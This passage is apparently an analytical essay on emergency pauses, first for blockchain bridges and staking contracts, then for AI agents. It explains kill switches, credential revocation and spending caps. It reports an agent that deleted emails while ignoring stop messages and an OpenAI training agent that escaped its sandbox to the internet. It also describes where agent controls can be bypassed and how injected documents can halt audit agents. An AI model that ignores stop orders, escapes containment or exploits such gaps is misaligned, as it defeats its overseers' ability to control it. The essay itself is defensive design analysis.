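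A heartbeat shows that enough signers could sign at some point during the year, but not that they could sign within half an hour on a Sunday night. If they lose their keys the day after a heartbeat, the committee still counts as active for another 364 days. A heartbeat also doesn't test whether the committee has permission to pause its assigned contract. CircuitBreaker doesn't check for that permission when the DAO assigns a committee, and an upgrade can remove it later. A thief with the committee's keys can also send heartbeats.

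A monthly interval would reveal lost keys much sooner and give the signers regular practice, but it would also give them more chances to forget. Monthly seems better for a committee that guards billions and has software to remind it.

### What the bytecode proof covers

*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) proves properties of the code that runs at CircuitBreaker's address, so the results don't depend on trusting the compiler. AI agents wrote the proofs under Baek's direction, and the proof-checking program Lean verified them.

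CircuitBreaker's registry records which committee may pause which contract. The main result is that if the registry starts empty, no sequence of valid blocks can make its lists and counters contradict each other, even if the DAO removes an entry in the middle of a pause. The proof assumes that the storage locations of any two possible addresses never clash. These locations are computed with a hash function, so a clash is possible, but Baek estimates that the chance is vanishingly small. A narrower result replaces this assumption with a check on a finite list of addresses, but it covers only one kind of change to the registry at a time. Baek ran this check as a script on the 19 entries that the live registry had on 7 October 2026, and they passed.

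Baek doesn't prove that a contract is paused after a committee gives the order, or that an active committee's order will succeed. These properties matter most for a failed halt. Auditors have checked some of this in other ways. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* forum thread, where the design was debated, reports two audits that found nothing above low severity. One of the firms, Cyfrin, also examined 41 formal properties of the source code. An automated prover confirmed 38, and the auditors checked the other three by hand.

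The proof is useful because the limits on a stolen key work only if the code enforces them correctly. But no proof about the code can show that the committee is honest, that its keys are safe or that it will notice an attack. CircuitBreaker can't distinguish a thief who has enough of the committee's keys from the committee itself.

### Safe pause and its cooling-off period

Five years before CircuitBreaker, *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (Ivanov, Guo and Yan, 2021) proposed a pause with a looser trigger and a similar time limit. The paper addresses the risk from ordinary tokens whose owners can use a single key to freeze transfers, create new tokens or replace the code. In its "safe pause", any one of a board of trustees can freeze all of a token's transactions. The contract lifts the freeze when a deadline passes, and nobody can impose another until a cooling-off period has ended.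 More dangerous actions, such as upgrades, need a vote of the trustees and a delay that gives users time to sell.

In the terms of the threshold table, safe pause is 1-of-n, so a single available trustee can freeze the token in an emergency, but so can a thief with a single stolen key. The time limits are meant to reduce the harm such a thief can do. Ivanov and colleagues don't recommend specific lengths, but if a freeze lasts three days and the cooling-off period seven, a thief who freezes the token at every opportunity can stop it 30% of the time.

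The cooling-off period is the most doubtful part of the design. It guarantees users time to trade, but nobody can pause the token during it. A thief who knows of a bug and has stolen one trustee's key can freeze the token, wait for the freeze to expire, and then exploit the bug during the cooling-off period. Without the bug, the thief could only use the key to cause a nuisance. An honest trustee can also leave the token exposed by pausing it for a false alarm shortly before a real attack.

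The library also has a function that lets a trustee lift the freeze. If this function works before the deadline, a thief with one key could undo a genuine emergency freeze, and the cooling-off period would then prevent the honest trustees from restoring it. Lido's design avoids both problems because a committee loses its pause power after using it, and the DAO can appoint another committee at any time.

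### A halt that anyone can buy

Snowbridge's proposed pause has no key to steal. Anyone could halt the whole bridge by putting down a deposit, for now 100,000 DOT, the currency of the Polkadot network. The original text, from May 2026, left it to the Polkadot Fellowship, the network's body of technical experts, to judge the caller afterwards. There were three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Deposit | Bridge |
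|---|---|---|
| The Fellowship finds the halt genuine | Refunded | Stays closed until the Fellowship orders it to resume |
| The Fellowship finds it malicious | Goes to the Polkadot treasury | Resumes automatically |
| Nobody decides within seven days | Refunded | Resumes automatically |

The Snowbridge team took the idea of a deposit from safe mode, an existing Polkadot feature, but rejected safe mode itself because it filters activity on an entire chain. On BridgeHub, it would also have frozen identity services and the bridge to Kusama, a sister network.

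A deposit deters only people who would gain less from a halt than they expect to forfeit, which is the value of the deposit times the chance of losing it. If the deposit is worth $200,000 and voters punish 90% of malicious halts, the expected loss is $180,000. A competitor, or a trader with a large bet on the price of a token, might easily gain more than that, and the loss would hardly matter to a government that wants to shut the bridge down.

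The seven-day rule weakens the deterrent further because the caller gets the deposit back after a timeout. The rule refunds it even though it assumes an unresolved halt was probably a bad one, since a real incident would have been resolved within a week. If governance doesn't act, an attacker can use the same 100,000 DOT to close the bridge again the next week, and the only cost is having the money tied up. Keeping part of the deposit after a timeout would fix this, but honest callers whom governance ignored would lose money too.

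Honest callers already have little reason to take part. They get no reward for being right and lose their whole deposit if the voters misjudge them. With a 5% chance of a wrong verdict, an outsider who saves the bridge loses $10,000 on average. A deposit ten times as large would deter attackers who stand to gain up to $1.8 million, but it would also raise the outsider's expected loss to $100,000. So the callers would probably be the bridge's team and large holders with money at risk.

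The team suggests that monitoring software with a funded account could one day trigger the halt automatically. This would solve the speed problem but reintroduce a key worth stealing, because a thief who obtained it could stop the bridge using somebody else's deposit.

### The Fellowship's objections

By the Polkadot Technical Fellowship's call in August 2026, the plan had changed so that OpenGov, the voting system open to all DOT holders, would decide whether to refund the deposit. Bastian Köcher argued that the Fellowship shouldn't have the power to hold the bridge, because its members would be personally exposed to legal pressure and could hardly refuse a government's demand. Signature thresholds aren't designed for this kind of compromise, since every key stays with its rightful owner. A public vote makes such pressure harder to apply, but it probably also makes a false halt last longer.

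Domenico Valles had opposed a similar deposit for Polkadot's main asset chain because it would give a nation state a cheap way to shut down economic activity. He was more comfortable with it on a bridge, given how often thieves have emptied bridges. He hoped that a small vote among verified individuals could eventually replace the deposit. Köcher replied that an attacker might be willing to sacrifice an identity as well as the money, so the main deterrent would still be the cost of repeating the attack.

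Participants in Lido's forum thread had discussed another option a few months before the call, though nobody proposed it there. A contract could let anyone pause it by proving on the blockchain that one of its basic rules has been broken, such as the rule that the tokens in circulation match the reserves. A proof costs an honest caller nothing, and an attacker can't produce one while the rules hold. The Lido contributor who brought up the idea noted that outside events can ruin a protocol without breaking any of its rules. The design is also harder to apply to a bridge, because a bridge's central rule concerns two chains, and a contract on one can get information about the other only through a bridge, possibly the one under attack.

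### The expiry dilemma

A pause that expires automatically stops a thief from freezing the system for good, but it also expires during a real attack if nobody has fixed the problem by then. If a pause has no time limit, the money stays locked for as long as the people who can release it are absent, divided or compromised.

An example with invented numbers shows what the right length for a pause depends on. A bridge holds $20 million, and half of its halts are hostile or mistaken. Each day of needless closure costs users $100,000. The chance that the repair is still unfinished is 20% after 7 days, 4% after 21 days and 1% after 60 days. Nobody can lift or extend the pause by hand. If the bridge reopens before the repair is finished, a thief takes all the money, or 10% of it if an outflow cap limits the loss until someone halts the bridge again.

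| Length of pause | Expected cost per halt, no outflow cap | Expected cost per halt, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $2.35 million | $0.55 million |
| 21 days | $1.45 million | $1.09 million |
| 60 days | $3.10 million | $3.01 million |

Without a cap, reopening too early is so expensive that a three-week pause is better than a one-week pause. A cap limits the loss from being wrong about the attack, which makes one week the best of the three pause lengths.

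This matters for Snowbridge because its proposed seven-day limit relies on the outflow caps to protect the money after the bridge reopens. The caps are a separate project and might well come later. If the team builds the pause first, it should start with a longer limit and shorten it once the caps work. The team has already asked whether two or three weeks would be safer.

Lido based the 21-day pause on how long its governance takes to act. A vote takes five days, and a repeat vote takes another five if the first doesn't reach a quorum. Dual Governance, a system that lets holders of Lido's staked-ether token delay decisions they oppose, adds at least four more. These add up to 14 days, and the remaining week gives the DAO time to investigate and prepare the vote. The pause is almost twice as long as the 11 days allowed by the last GateSeals, so a compromised committee can also do almost twice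 the damage. If the first vote succeeds, the DAO could end a hostile pause after about nine days.

Lido calls this a worst case, but it includes only the shortest possible delay under Dual Governance. According to Lido's *LIP-28*, the delay can last up to 45 days before the dispute moves to another stage. Two votes and a 45-day delay take 55 days, so the 21-day pause would end more than a month too early. The DAO can set pauses of up to 60 days, which would cover even this case but would also let any hostile pause last that long.

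Lido dealt with such disputes by adding another committee instead. Five of its six members can turn a temporary GateSeal pause into one that lasts until the DAO ends it. They can't start a pause, and they can act only while Dual Governance is in one of its exceptional phases. An indefinite freeze is therefore possible again, but a thief would need the keys of two committees during one of those phases. The rule was written for GateSeal, but it acts on the paused contracts themselves, so it should also work for CircuitBreaker pauses.

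The Snowbridge team takes a week of silence from governance as a sign that the halt was probably a false alarm and reopens the bridge, whereas Lido lets a pause continue when a decision is blocked. Lido's approach seems safer, because an attacker can choose when to strike and would prefer a time when governance is in trouble. Silence is good evidence of a false alarm only if the people who should respond are known to be available. Snowbridge's proposal lets its governing body extend a halt, but that doesn't help if the body can't act.

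Making a long pause less harmful to users would ease the dilemma. *Axient* (2026), a design for markets in which people bet on events with borrowed money, has a guardian who can stop only actions that add risk. Traders can still reduce their positions during the pause, though the design guarantees only that the pause won't disable the functions they need, not that they will find a buyer. The approach also suits lending protocols, because users could still reduce their risk during a pause. A bridge can't copy it easily, because honest users and thieves both take funds out through withdrawals.

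### Who can lift the halt

Lido and Snowbridge both separate the power to stop from the power to resume. In the circuit breaker module of Cosmos's software kit for building blockchains, however, any address with permission to block a type of message can also unblock it. Someone who stops the chain by mistake can therefore restart it within minutes. But a thief with one such key can lift everyone else's halt, and the honest keyholders can then only keep reimposing it.

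When the powers to pause and restart a system are held separately, a thief with the pause key can't restart a system under attack. Honest mistakes also last longer, however. A Lido committee that pauses the wrong contract has to wait for the DAO to unpause it. This is a good tradeoff for a system that holds other people's money, because a false halt usually just causes a delay, while a premature restart can lose all of it.

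| Design | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Resume authority | Worst case if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lido GateSeal | Committee, once | A fixed list of contracts | Up to 14 days | DAO or timer | All listed contracts stop for up to 14 days |
| Lido CircuitBreaker | Assigned committee, once per contract | One contract at a time | 21 days | DAO or timer | Each of the committee's contracts stops once, for up to 21 days |
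| Safe pause | Any one trustee | All transactions of one token | Fixed deadline, length left open | Timer, possibly a trustee | Repeated freezes, and a theft while nobody can pause |
| Snowbridge (proposed) | Anyone with 100,000 DOT | The whole bridge | Seven days unless governance decides otherwise | OpenGov under the August plan, or timer | Repeated closures of up to a week, or reopening during an attack |

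The last column assumes that the resume authority is sound. For Lido, that authority is a vote of token holders, and such votes often depend on very few people. Madhwal and colleagues found that in the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. Leaving the decision to such a small group may help in an emergency because its members can agree faster, but an attacker also needs to bribe or deceive fewer people.

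### Giving a power up

StakeWise asked its token holders to give up the power it had used to recover $20.7 million after the Balancer theft. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* explains that the DAO owned the token contracts, so it could authorize accounts to create and destroy tokens in anyone's wallet. The seven members of the emergency multisig gave the DAO's wallet that authority, used it to destroy the thief's tokens and create replacements, and then revoked it.

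This was the multisig's first use of its emergency powers, and StakeWise wanted it to be the last. A thief with the same control could have destroyed any user's tokens and created new ones for himself. According to Parallel's *Add osETH as PAR collateral on Ethereum*, four of the seven keys were enough to act. StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* therefore proposed that the DAO give up ownership of both token contracts, after which no one could reclaim it. The multisig would remain, but only to block malicious decisions by the DAO.

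Removing the owner would also prevent anyone from giving new applications the right to create tokens. StakeWise still planned to launch such an application on Gnosis Chain, so it proposed to keep ownership there until after the launch, which would leave the risk in place until then.

If another thief took StakeWise's tokens on Ethereum after the change, the multisig couldn't get them back. The proposal is still reasonable, because an attacker who deceived four signers or stole their keys could put every holder's tokens at risk, and the November rescue had just shown attackers how to use that power. A narrower power, such as freezing stolen tokens for a few days while the DAO votes, would keep some chance of a rescue without letting anyone create tokens. StakeWise would have to build it before giving up ownership.

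## How an AI agent that can pay or use tools is stopped

On a bridge, the contract that holds the money can also hold the switch that stops it. An AI agent's payment passes through several pieces of software, often run by different companies, and each can have its own switch. Suppose the small firm's invoice agent is about to pay a supplier $600:

1. The agent's software sends the invoice and the conversation so far to the model, which may run on another company's servers.
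2. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool, the supplier and the amount.
3. The agent's software, a process on the firm's own computer or in a data centre, turns the tool call into a request to the payment service.
4. It attaches an access token, a temporary digital pass that it obtained earlier from an identity service.
5. The payment service checks the token and any spending limit, accepts the payment and passes it to the bank.

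The firm can stop the agent at any of these steps, with different results.

| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model's provider, or whoever runs the connection to it | New decisions | Tool calls and scripts that the agent has already started |
| Running process | Whoever hosts the agent | The agent's current work | Sub-agents in other processes, and new runs |
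| Credentials | The firm's identity administrator | New access tokens | Requests with tokens that haven't expired |
| Payment service | The account's owner and the service | New payments from that account | The agent's work with other tools |
| Spending cap | The account's owner sets it and the service enforces it | Payments above the limit | Payments below it |

None of these halts cancels a payment that the service has already accepted. At best, the firm can ask the service to cancel the payment before it becomes final.

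### A stop message in the chat

Many people would first try to stop an agent by telling it to stop. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent program that was sorting her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. This worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected the agent to her real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking.

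Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to end the program on the Mac mini where it was running. By then, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue suspects that compaction was the cause, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. The real inbox was much larger than the test inbox, and Yue thinks the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is her own account, though she published screenshots of the messages the agent ignored.

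Compaction could explain why the agent didn't ask first, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agent kept going after the later stop messages, because those were new. The software may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. A stop message works only if the software delivers it and the model acts on it. Ending the process on the Mac mini depended on neither, so an agent that can spend money needs that kind of halt, even if its model usually follows instructions reliably.

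A stop button in the chat window can be much safer than a typed message telling the agent to stop, if the agent's software handles the button and ends the task without involving the model. Users often can't tell from the screen whether a button works this way, so it's worth testing it on a harmless task first.

### Blocking access to the model

One way to stop an agent is to cut it off from its model, because without the model it can't decide what to do next. MuleSoft, which makes software that connects business systems, sells a kill switch that does this by acting on model proxies, the servers that pass an agent's requests to a model.

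MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two rules that a company applies to each proxy. One flags suspicious behaviour, such as leaks of personal data or signs of prompt injection, and the other blocks an agent, but only after a person decides to quarantine it. A reviewer who misses an alert may not get another for an hour, because by default the software waits that long before repeating the same alert about the same agent.

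MuleSoft lets an operator stop a single request, a session (one conversation or task), one agent, or every agent in the company's account. If the invoice agent misreads one bill, the firm might stop only that request. If a fraudster's hidden instruction has taken over the conversation, stopping the session or the whole agent would be better. MuleSoft argues that on most platforms operators can only shut down the system that all the agents share, which takes minutes and interrupts the healthy ones. Operators have less reason to hesitate over an unclear alert when the halt is narrow and they can undo it in seconds. This is a good argument for narrow halts, provided the operator can tell how far the problem has spread.

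According to MuleSoft's setup instructions, quarantining an agent blocks its traffic only at proxies to which the operator's company has applied the kill-switch rule, and the feature works only on gateways that the company runs itself. MuleSoft's announcement describes a broader block, in which no proxy in the system will carry a quarantined agent's traffic. Both rules must also identify agents in the same way, or the operator may quarantine a name that the second rule doesn't recognise. An agent that bypasses the proxies and connects directly to a model would also escape the block.

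Even a complete block on the model doesn't stop work the agent has already started. Suppose the invoice agent has written a program to pay 200 approved invoices. If the firm blocks the model after the tenth payment, the program can still make the other 190 because it no longer needs the model.

MuleSoft also promises that a restored agent returns to the exact state it was in before the halt. If a payment went through during the halt, the agent may pay the same invoice again, so the firm should compare the agent's records with the payment service's before restoring it. The firm can also give each payment a unique reference number and have the service refuse duplicates.

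### How OpenAI stops its own jobs

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's own research jobs, such as training runs and tests, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Customers can't use this system to stop agents in their own businesses.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI stops a job. OpenAI's monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job asks for model output, the servers that run the model check its permission and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers save the result of an earlier permission check and reuse it for a short time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

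The check runs on the servers that host the model, so it works even if the researchers forgot to build a stop function into their own program. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone disables or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers, which include all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. This prevents one kind of failed halt but makes false halts more likely, since a fault in Control Room can stop research when no model has done anything wrong.

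Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time people may need to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the alert procedure. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging such activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

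If every step takes as long as the targets allow, a halt comes a little over an hour after the first sign of trouble, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of that time. The main strength of OpenAI's rule is that a person must pause the job when a case is unclear. MuleSoft's system also relies on a person, but its agent keeps running while the reviewer is undecided or asleep. OpenAI's rule suits research jobs especially well, because a false alarm mostly wastes the company's own time and computing power. A shop whose agent handles customers' orders has more to lose from stopping it whenever there is doubt.

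OpenAI faced such a decision on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training exercise got around the barrier between its closed environment and the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

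If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the responders took about five times as long as it allowed. A faster switch would hardly have helped, because almost all the delay came between the start of the review and the order to stop. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, linked the incident to efforts by American lawmakers to require kill switches.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. During research, software now stops a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞, so the clearest cases are stopped without waiting for a person. When employees use a model in their daily work, it can read internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolating the model and more on its behaviour and monitoring.

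For public services, OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model in an emergency. If it withdrew the model behind the invoice agent, the agent would stop making decisions, but every other customer's agent that uses the same model might stop too. The firm running the invoice agent can halt it through its own control over the agent's process, credentials and payment account.

### Ending the process and keeping it from restarting

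The firm can also end the agent's process, as Yue did on her Mac mini. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents a command that ends one session of an agent running in Microsoft's cloud. If the command succeeds, the cloud service returns only a confirmation, so an operator who stops the invoice agent this way still has to check with the payment service whether the last payment went through.

Many agents restart automatically when a trigger occurs, such as the arrival of a new invoice, so an operator who stops one run also has to disable the trigger. In Notion, a workplace application for notes and documents, an administrator can switch off an agent so that its triggers no longer start it, according to Notion's *Update agent status*. Notion can also pause an agent when the agent or the workspace reaches a credit limit.

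ServiceNow sells software for company help desks and other internal services. Its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes software that detects when a trigger keeps starting an agent on the same records. The software sends alerts and can automatically disable the trigger once the repetitions pass a threshold. It is meant to save customers from paying for useless runs. It would probably catch an invoice agent stuck in a loop on one bill, but not one that pays a single forged bill of $30,000.

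An agent is harder to stop when it has started sub-agents to do parts of a job, for example one for each supplier. The sub-agents may run as separate processes, so ending the first agent's process doesn't necessarily end theirs. To be sure of stopping them all, an operator needs a record of every sub-agent or a system that ends the whole group at once.

### Withdrawing the agent's credentials

If an agent can't get an access token, the tools it uses will eventually reject its requests, wherever it is running. Okta, which manages logins for people and software, lets administrators cut off an agent this way and advertises the feature as an "instant kill switch" that provides "containment across every system".

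Okta's more cautious support instructions describe the kill switch as manual. Neither a broken rule nor unusual behaviour triggers it. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty.

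Disabling three components takes longer than pressing one button, and an administrator in a hurry may miss a component. If several agents get their tokens from the same authorization server, disabling it also prevents all of them from getting new ones, even if the administrator meant to stop only one agent.

Old tokens keep working after an administrator disables the agent because services usually check them without contacting the identity service. The identity service signs each token and writes an expiry time into it, so a payment service can check both by itself. Checking every request with the identity service would make the old token stop working at once, but an outage of the identity service would then stop every payment. OpenAI's servers make a similar compromise by reusing a permission check for up to 35 seconds, whereas access tokens commonly last an hour.

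Okta's Agent Gateway is a checkpoint between agents and the tools they use. According to Okta, when an administrator deactivates an agent that sends its requests through the gateway, the gateway blocks those requests even if their tokens have not expired, and the agent has to authenticate again after reactivation. The halt therefore takes effect when the agent tries to use a tool, just as the OP Stack's bridge checks its pause switch when it pays out. Okta is also introducing Universal Logout for AI Agents, which SecurityBrief describes as a way to revoke tokens across several systems.

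Even a permanent ban doesn't always end an agent's access immediately. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for another system that manages agents, distinguishes suspension, which an operator can undo, from revocation, which is permanent. After either one, the agent can't pass its authority on to other agents, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire, so a sub-agent that received a token a minute earlier could presumably keep using it.

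Deactivating an agent in Okta leaves its keys unchanged. If a firm stopped the agent because someone had copied its key, the firm has to replace the key before reactivating the agent. Otherwise the thief can use the copied key to get new tokens as soon as the agent is active again.

### Limits and revocation in payment systems

The payment service is the best place to stop a payment, because every payment from the account has to pass through it. A block there stops payments by the agent, its sub-agents and any program it has left running, whatever access tokens they hold. The firm should therefore usually block the payment account first, then end the agent's process and disable its triggers, and clean up the credentials last. The block doesn't affect the agent's other tools, so an agent that is also sending confidential files to a stranger will keep sending them until the firm ends its process.

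Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, limits an agent's spending through signed authorisations called mandates. If the user is present, they approve the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. Each mandate is tied to a particular purchase, so ten open mandates of $200 each expose the user to a loss of $2,000.

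A mandate ends automatically at its deadline. Cancelling it earlier is difficult, as with an access token, because a seller who checks only the signature and the deadline can't tell that the user has cancelled. Early cancellation is reliable only if the seller or the payment company checks the mandate's current status before taking the money. The user can also block the card or bank account behind the mandate.

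Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a contract called Spend Permissions to users of its smart-contract wallets. The user names an account, such as an AI agent's, that may spend from the wallet, and sets the token it may spend, the amount allowed in each period, and the start and end dates. The contract checks every payment and refuses any that would exceed the allowance. The user can revoke the permission by sending a transaction, and the contract refuses all further payments once the blockchain has processed it. If the blockchain processes a payment from the agent before the revocation, nobody can reverse that payment.

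Visa and Mastercard announced agent payments in April 2025. Their systems give an agent a substitute for the card number, so the user or the bank can block the agent's access without cancelling the card. A block may not stop purchases the bank has already approved, because shops often collect the money later. Card customers can still dispute a charge afterwards.

### The most an agent can spend after a halt

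Suppose the invoice agent may spend up to $1,000 an hour, and its access token works for 10 minutes after the firm revokes the agent's access. The payment service receives no notice of the revocation. The agent has spent nothing in the past hour when someone tricks it into paying forged invoices as fast as it can.

If the limit covers any 60-minute period, the agent can spend at most $1,000 before the token expires. If the limit resets on the hour, the agent can spend up to $2,000. For example, if the firm revokes access at 13:55 and the token expires at 14:05, the agent can spend $1,000 before 14:00 and another $1,000 after. Spend Permissions also renew the allowance at fixed times, so the same doubling can occur. With a bucket that holds $1,000 and refills at $1,000 an hour, the agent can spend at most about $1,167 in the ten minutes between revocation and expiry.

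The agent can also spend money before the firm notices the problem. Let L be the hourly limit and T the number of hours from the first forged payment until the token expires. The agent can spend at most L × ⌈T⌉ if the limit applies to any 60-minute period, and L × (⌈T⌉ + 1) if it resets on the hour, where ⌈T⌉ is T rounded up to a whole number.

| Time before the firm revokes access | Time until the token expires | Limit on any 60 minutes | Limit that resets on the hour |
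|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 45 minutes | 55 minutes | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | $3,000 | $4,000 |

In the last row, the firm takes as long to act as OpenAI's reviewers did in September. Making the token expire immediately wouldn't reduce the worst-case loss, because two and a half hours also rounds up to three. Noticing the problem within 45 minutes would save $2,000. Token lifetime matters much more without a spending cap, since the agent could empty the account in the 10 minutes before the token expires.

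These figures assume the service counts a payment against the limit as soon as it approves it. If it counts only payments that have reached the bank, the agent can submit a hundred invoices before the first one is counted. The limit must also apply to the whole account. If three sub-agents each have their own $1,000 limit, together they can spend $3,000 under the conditions in the first row, or $6,000 if the limits reset on the hour.

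As with a bridge's cap, a shorter window helps mainly when the halt is quick. With a limit of $250 in any 15 minutes, the agent could spend only $250 in the 10 minutes after a prompt revocation, but it could spend $2,750 if the firm took two and a half hours to act. The lower limit would also block the genuine $600 invoice unless someone at the firm approved it separately.

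## When the agent's kill switch is the target

An intruder who gets into an AI agent's controls may be able to stop the agent, prevent its owner from stopping it, or give it new instructions. Giving it new instructions is usually the most useful to a thief. A thief seems to have done this in March 2025 to steal from AIXBT, a market-commentary bot, in the best-documented theft through an agent's control panel. There seems to be no public record of anyone using an agent's kill switch against its owner, so the evidence about that risk comes from warnings and from attacks on similar controls in other systems.

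For the small firm's invoice agent, the damage depends on what else the stolen login can do.

| Control | If the login can only stop things | If it has full administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model | Block the agent, or every agent in the company | Release an agent that the firm has blocked |
| Running process | End the current run | Restart the agent with different instructions |
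| Credentials | Cut the agent off from its tools | Create a working login for the thief |
| Payment account | Block payments | Raise the spending limit and pay the thief |

The powers in the middle column mostly delay payments to suppliers. Those in the right-hand column can cost the firm the money, and they let an intruder undo each halt as soon as the firm imposes it. The firm then needs a control that the intruder doesn't hold, such as a call to the bank to block the account. It should keep the payment account under a different login from the agent, and give whoever is on call at night a login that can only impose halts.

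Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes MuleSoft's promise that its kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That promise concerns a misbehaving agent, not an intruder with a stolen operator login. MuleSoft also logs who ordered each halt and how far it reached, and links the entries cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. After a break-in, the log would help the firm work out which halts to lift, but it would attribute them to the employee whose login the intruder used.

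### The theft through AIXBT's dashboard

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and in March 2025 it also controlled a wallet. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder got into the agent's dashboard at 2:00 UTC on 18 March and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, out of the wallet.

The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published the same day, contains two explanations of the theft. The agent's pseudonymous maintainer, 0rxbt, called it a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block thought the attacker had probably coaxed the agent with a series of social media posts, but noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account.

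The maintainer was in a better position to know, and the database entry matches that account, although it may be based on the maintainer's own statements. The maintainer also had a reason to prefer this version. AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% that day, and investors would presumably forgive a badly protected login sooner than an agent that strangers can persuade to send them money.

If the maintainer is right, the attacker's instructions came through the channel the agent was supposed to obey, so even a model with excellent resistance to prompt injection might have made the same transfers. A spending limit would have helped only if the attacker couldn't change it from the dashboard.

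The theft is much weaker evidence about kill switches, because the intruder had no need to stop the agent and nobody has reported an attempt to disable a kill switch. The team responded by pausing the dashboard, changing servers and moving its keys. If an agent's only stop button is on the dashboard, pausing the dashboard would also remove the button, so the owner needs a second way to stop the agent.

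### Stryker and the remote wipe

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, managed its employees' devices through Microsoft Intune, which lets administrators set security rules and remotely erase lost laptops. On 11 March 2026, an intruder used Intune to erase Stryker's systems. Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter that the wipe had made laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable.

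A group calling itself Handala, which researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the group claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems and shut offices in 79 countries. Stryker's website listed employees in only 61 countries, so the group probably exaggerated. The disruption was still serious. Stryker sent more than 5,000 workers home in Ireland, and one employee told the Irish Examiner that people with Outlook on their personal phones lost the data on those phones.

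Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed custom-made implants. The company was still restoring systems on 23 March, twelve days after the attack, although its medical products kept working. That day it also said the intruder had used a malicious file to hide activity, correcting its earlier statement that it had found no malware. The wipe itself still came from a built-in command in a legitimate tool.

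Agent kill switches resemble Intune in that both let an administrator act on many machines or agents from one console, and a thief with the right login can do the same. But a wipe destroys data, while most agent halts leave everything in place. If an intruder quarantined every agent in a company, the operators could release them soon after regaining control. The Stryker wipe is a closer analogy for a switch that permanently revokes an agent's identity or deletes its records, and a good reason to keep such functions out of the emergency stop.

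A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised companies to give each administrator only the permissions the job requires and to use phishing-resistant login methods. It also recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices.

The second approval makes sense for a wipe, since a company rarely has to erase thousands of devices within minutes. Requiring it for every agent halt would delay urgent ones. A better rule would let one operator stop a single agent but require two to stop all of them or to release an agent from quarantine. The software would also have to limit how many agents one operator could stop in an hour, so that an attacker with one stolen login couldn't stop them all one at a time.

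### Stop signals that arrive with the documents

Some stops need no login. A model may end its work when a particular signal appears in its input. This seems convenient in an emergency, but an agent's input also includes emails, web pages and invoices from strangers, so anyone who can get text into that input may be able to stop the agent.

In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik explains how a halt affects agents that evaluate or audit something. In a common design, the model's output determines which tool runs next. If the model stops, no further tool runs, so the agent neither finishes the check nor collects evidence. The subject of an audit could then end it by supplying a document that makes the model stop.

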